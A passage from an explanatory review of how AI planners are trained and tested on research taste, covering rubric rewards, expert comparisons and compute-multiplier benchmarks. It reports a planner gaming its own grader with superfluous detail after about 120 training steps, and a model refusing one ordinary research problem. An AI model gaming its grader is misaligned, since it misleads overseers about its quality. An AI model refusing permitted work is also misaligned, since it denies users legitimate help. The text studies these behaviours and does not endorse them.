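The 61% figure is easy to beat, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. The two papers in a comparison usually have different first reviewers, so one strict reviewer can reverse the order even if the reviewers agree about quality. The reward model, by contrast, only had to predict one scientist's comparisons. Also, most of the conferences were in computer science, and their reviewers scored finished papers instead of short hypotheses.

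It is also below the attainable maximum. A model that always chose the majority judgment would match a randomly chosen reviewer about 73% of the time, according to the earlier formula for expert disagreement.

The reward model had another advantage because its prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses. Scientists tended to rate ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable, but less novel. A simple rule based on that resemblance might achieve some of the same accuracy. The closest baseline measured each idea's distance from the puzzle, not from the scientist's own hypotheses.

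The ratings also provide little information about null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no relationship. None of the 26 models proposed them as often as the scientists did in their papers, and the scientists rated only the models' ideas. The training data must therefore have contained few null hypotheses, so the reward model had little chance to learn how scientists value them. In flood planning, the equivalent is a plan that leaves a district alone. If the planner seldom writes such plans, it won't learn from emergency managers' ratings when to recommend one.

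Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the study shows how well a model can learn scientists' expectations, not whether those expectations are right.

### Rubrics extracted from published papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using criteria drawn from specialists' papers rather than specialists' ratings. For each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, another model, Llama 4 Maverick, wrote candidate examples, each containing a description of the problem the researchers had faced and a rubric of 15 points that a good plan should cover. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each rubric to 10 points and kept the best example from each paper.

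In one example, the goal is to design a system that improves the written descriptions language models rely on when they use tools. Some rubric points repeat requirements from the goal, such as that the system must be fully automatic. Others, such as a rule for when to stop revising a description, appear only in the paper. The planner is given only the goal, so it has to anticipate these.

A frozen copy of the original Qwen model grades the plans. Grading is easier than planning because the grader sees the rubric and a summary of the paper's solution, much as the legal judges did better with a reference answer. For each rubric point, the grader also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which cover matters such as vague detail, overlooked flaws and needless cost. A point counts only if that part breaks none of them. The reward is

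$$r = \frac{\text{rubric points satisfied}}{\text{rubric points in total}} - \text{penalty}$$

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies 6 of 10 points earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it is too long. Without the limit, the planner could raise its score by writing longer plans that touched on more points. GRPO then trains the planner on groups of eight plans, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

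Supervised fine-tuning, which produced most of the gains in the emergency projects described earlier, made a smaller Qwen planner worse. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the planner satisfied 12.0% of rubric points before training, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning on the summarised solutions and 29.7% after reinforcement learning. The summaries were vague, and the planner copied their style while neglecting the stated requirements. Using only the rubrics or only the general guidelines for grading during reinforcement learning lowered the score to about 20%.

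A model trained on its own grades can also learn to raise them without writing better plans. After about 120 training steps, the Qwen grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. The plans had started to include superfluous detail, and Claude's ratings of their efficiency kept falling while the Qwen grader's ratings improved. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

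### What experts thought of the research plans

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from before and after training. For each of 100 goals, three of the experts compared the plans, spending up to 45 minutes on each comparison.

| Question | Trained planner preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall to a graduate student | 70.0% |
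| Meets the stated requirements better | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also considered 84% of the rubric points extracted by the models necessary for a good plan.

These experts favoured thorough plans even when they judged them harder to carry out, whereas Planorama's users favoured short ones. The rubrics reward a planner for covering more points, so training moved it towards the kind of plan the experts happened to prefer. The experts may have tolerated complexity because they weren't going to carry out the plans themselves. Nobody carried them out, so the experts' judgments about which plan would lead to better results are predictions.

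All three experts agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals, choosing the trained planner on 31 and the original on 2. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained planner on every goal, all three would have chosen the trained planner on about 34 goals and the original on about 3. The experts therefore seem to have generally preferred the trained planner's plans without agreeing much about which goals it had handled better.

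### Research plans in other fields

Goel and colleagues trained two more planners, one on medical papers and one on preprints from eight fields including physics, economics and mathematics. They tested each planner on subjects it had not been trained on. The medical planner improved on the original model by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on the preprints, where it also outperformed the planner trained on preprints.

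These are relative gains in the share of rubric points satisfied. The medical planner, for example, raised the share from 31.7% to 35.1% in computer science and from 29.9% to 37.1% in quantitative biology. Goel and colleagues suggest that the planners learned what makes a research plan good in any field. This is plausible because many of the seven guidelines apply to every field. The gains are also consistent with the planners learning a thorough style that the graders reward.

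No doctor, physicist or economist judged these plans. Three language models graded them against the rubrics, and the same three gave conflicting answers when they compared plans directly. The table shows how often each preferred the plans of a planner trained on the field in question to those of the original model:

| Judge | Preprints | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 69% |
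| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 29% |

Claude may be the least reliable of the three judges, since it matched the experts' majority verdict on only 50% of the machine-learning goals, compared with 75% for GPT-5. But without specialists in the other fields, there is no way to tell which judge is right about medicine. As in the earlier tests of domain shift in preference tuning, the evidence for transfer depends on language models' judgments of answer quality.

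### Choosing experiments by their results

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with experts by the results of the experiments each chose. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem and the best attempt set the standard, so a model had to beat the best of about three experts rather than the best of all 24.

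The experts and the models worked under the same conditions. They described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and they then decided what to try next. This arrangement separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. The computing limit was 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments.

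Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency with a compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed}}{\text{computing time the model needed}}$$

The expert's time and the model's time are both measured to the same score, the worse of their two final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 8 on one problem and 0.5 on another would average 2.

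Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between problems. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem from the experts' results as well barely changed the multiplier. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

Experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the research literature in the 540 model solutions they classified or in the experts' final solutions.

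### Why better results can mean less agreement

A similarly named test, Anthropic's TASTE, measures how well a model predicts which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. It contains 92 pairs, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. This is well above the 61% for peer reviewers, possibly because Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree. TASTE measures agreement with experts rather than the quality of research results, so a model loses a point for choosing the proposal that researchers liked less, even if that proposal would have led to the better discovery.

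Suppose an expert picks the better of two experiments 70% of the time. A model that copied all the expert's choices would also be right 70% of the time. A model that always picked the better experiment would agree with the expert only 70% of the time. One that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the expert's, would agree in $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$ of cases. A low agreement rate could therefore mean that a model chooses better than the experts or that it chooses worse.

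Training only on experts' choices tends to limit a planner to their level of skill, although the planner can do somewhat better by averaging out their individual mistakes. To go well beyond that level, it needs information about outcomes. TasteVal compares finished models, so it doesn't show what part preference tuning played in Opus 5.5's results.

Jaffe and Sherburn could measure results because each problem had a clear score that took minutes to compute. On four of the problems, they also tested models without access to that score or a description of how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never faced this harder version. Emergency planning is closer to the harder version, since a county can't test two evacuation plans in the same flood.
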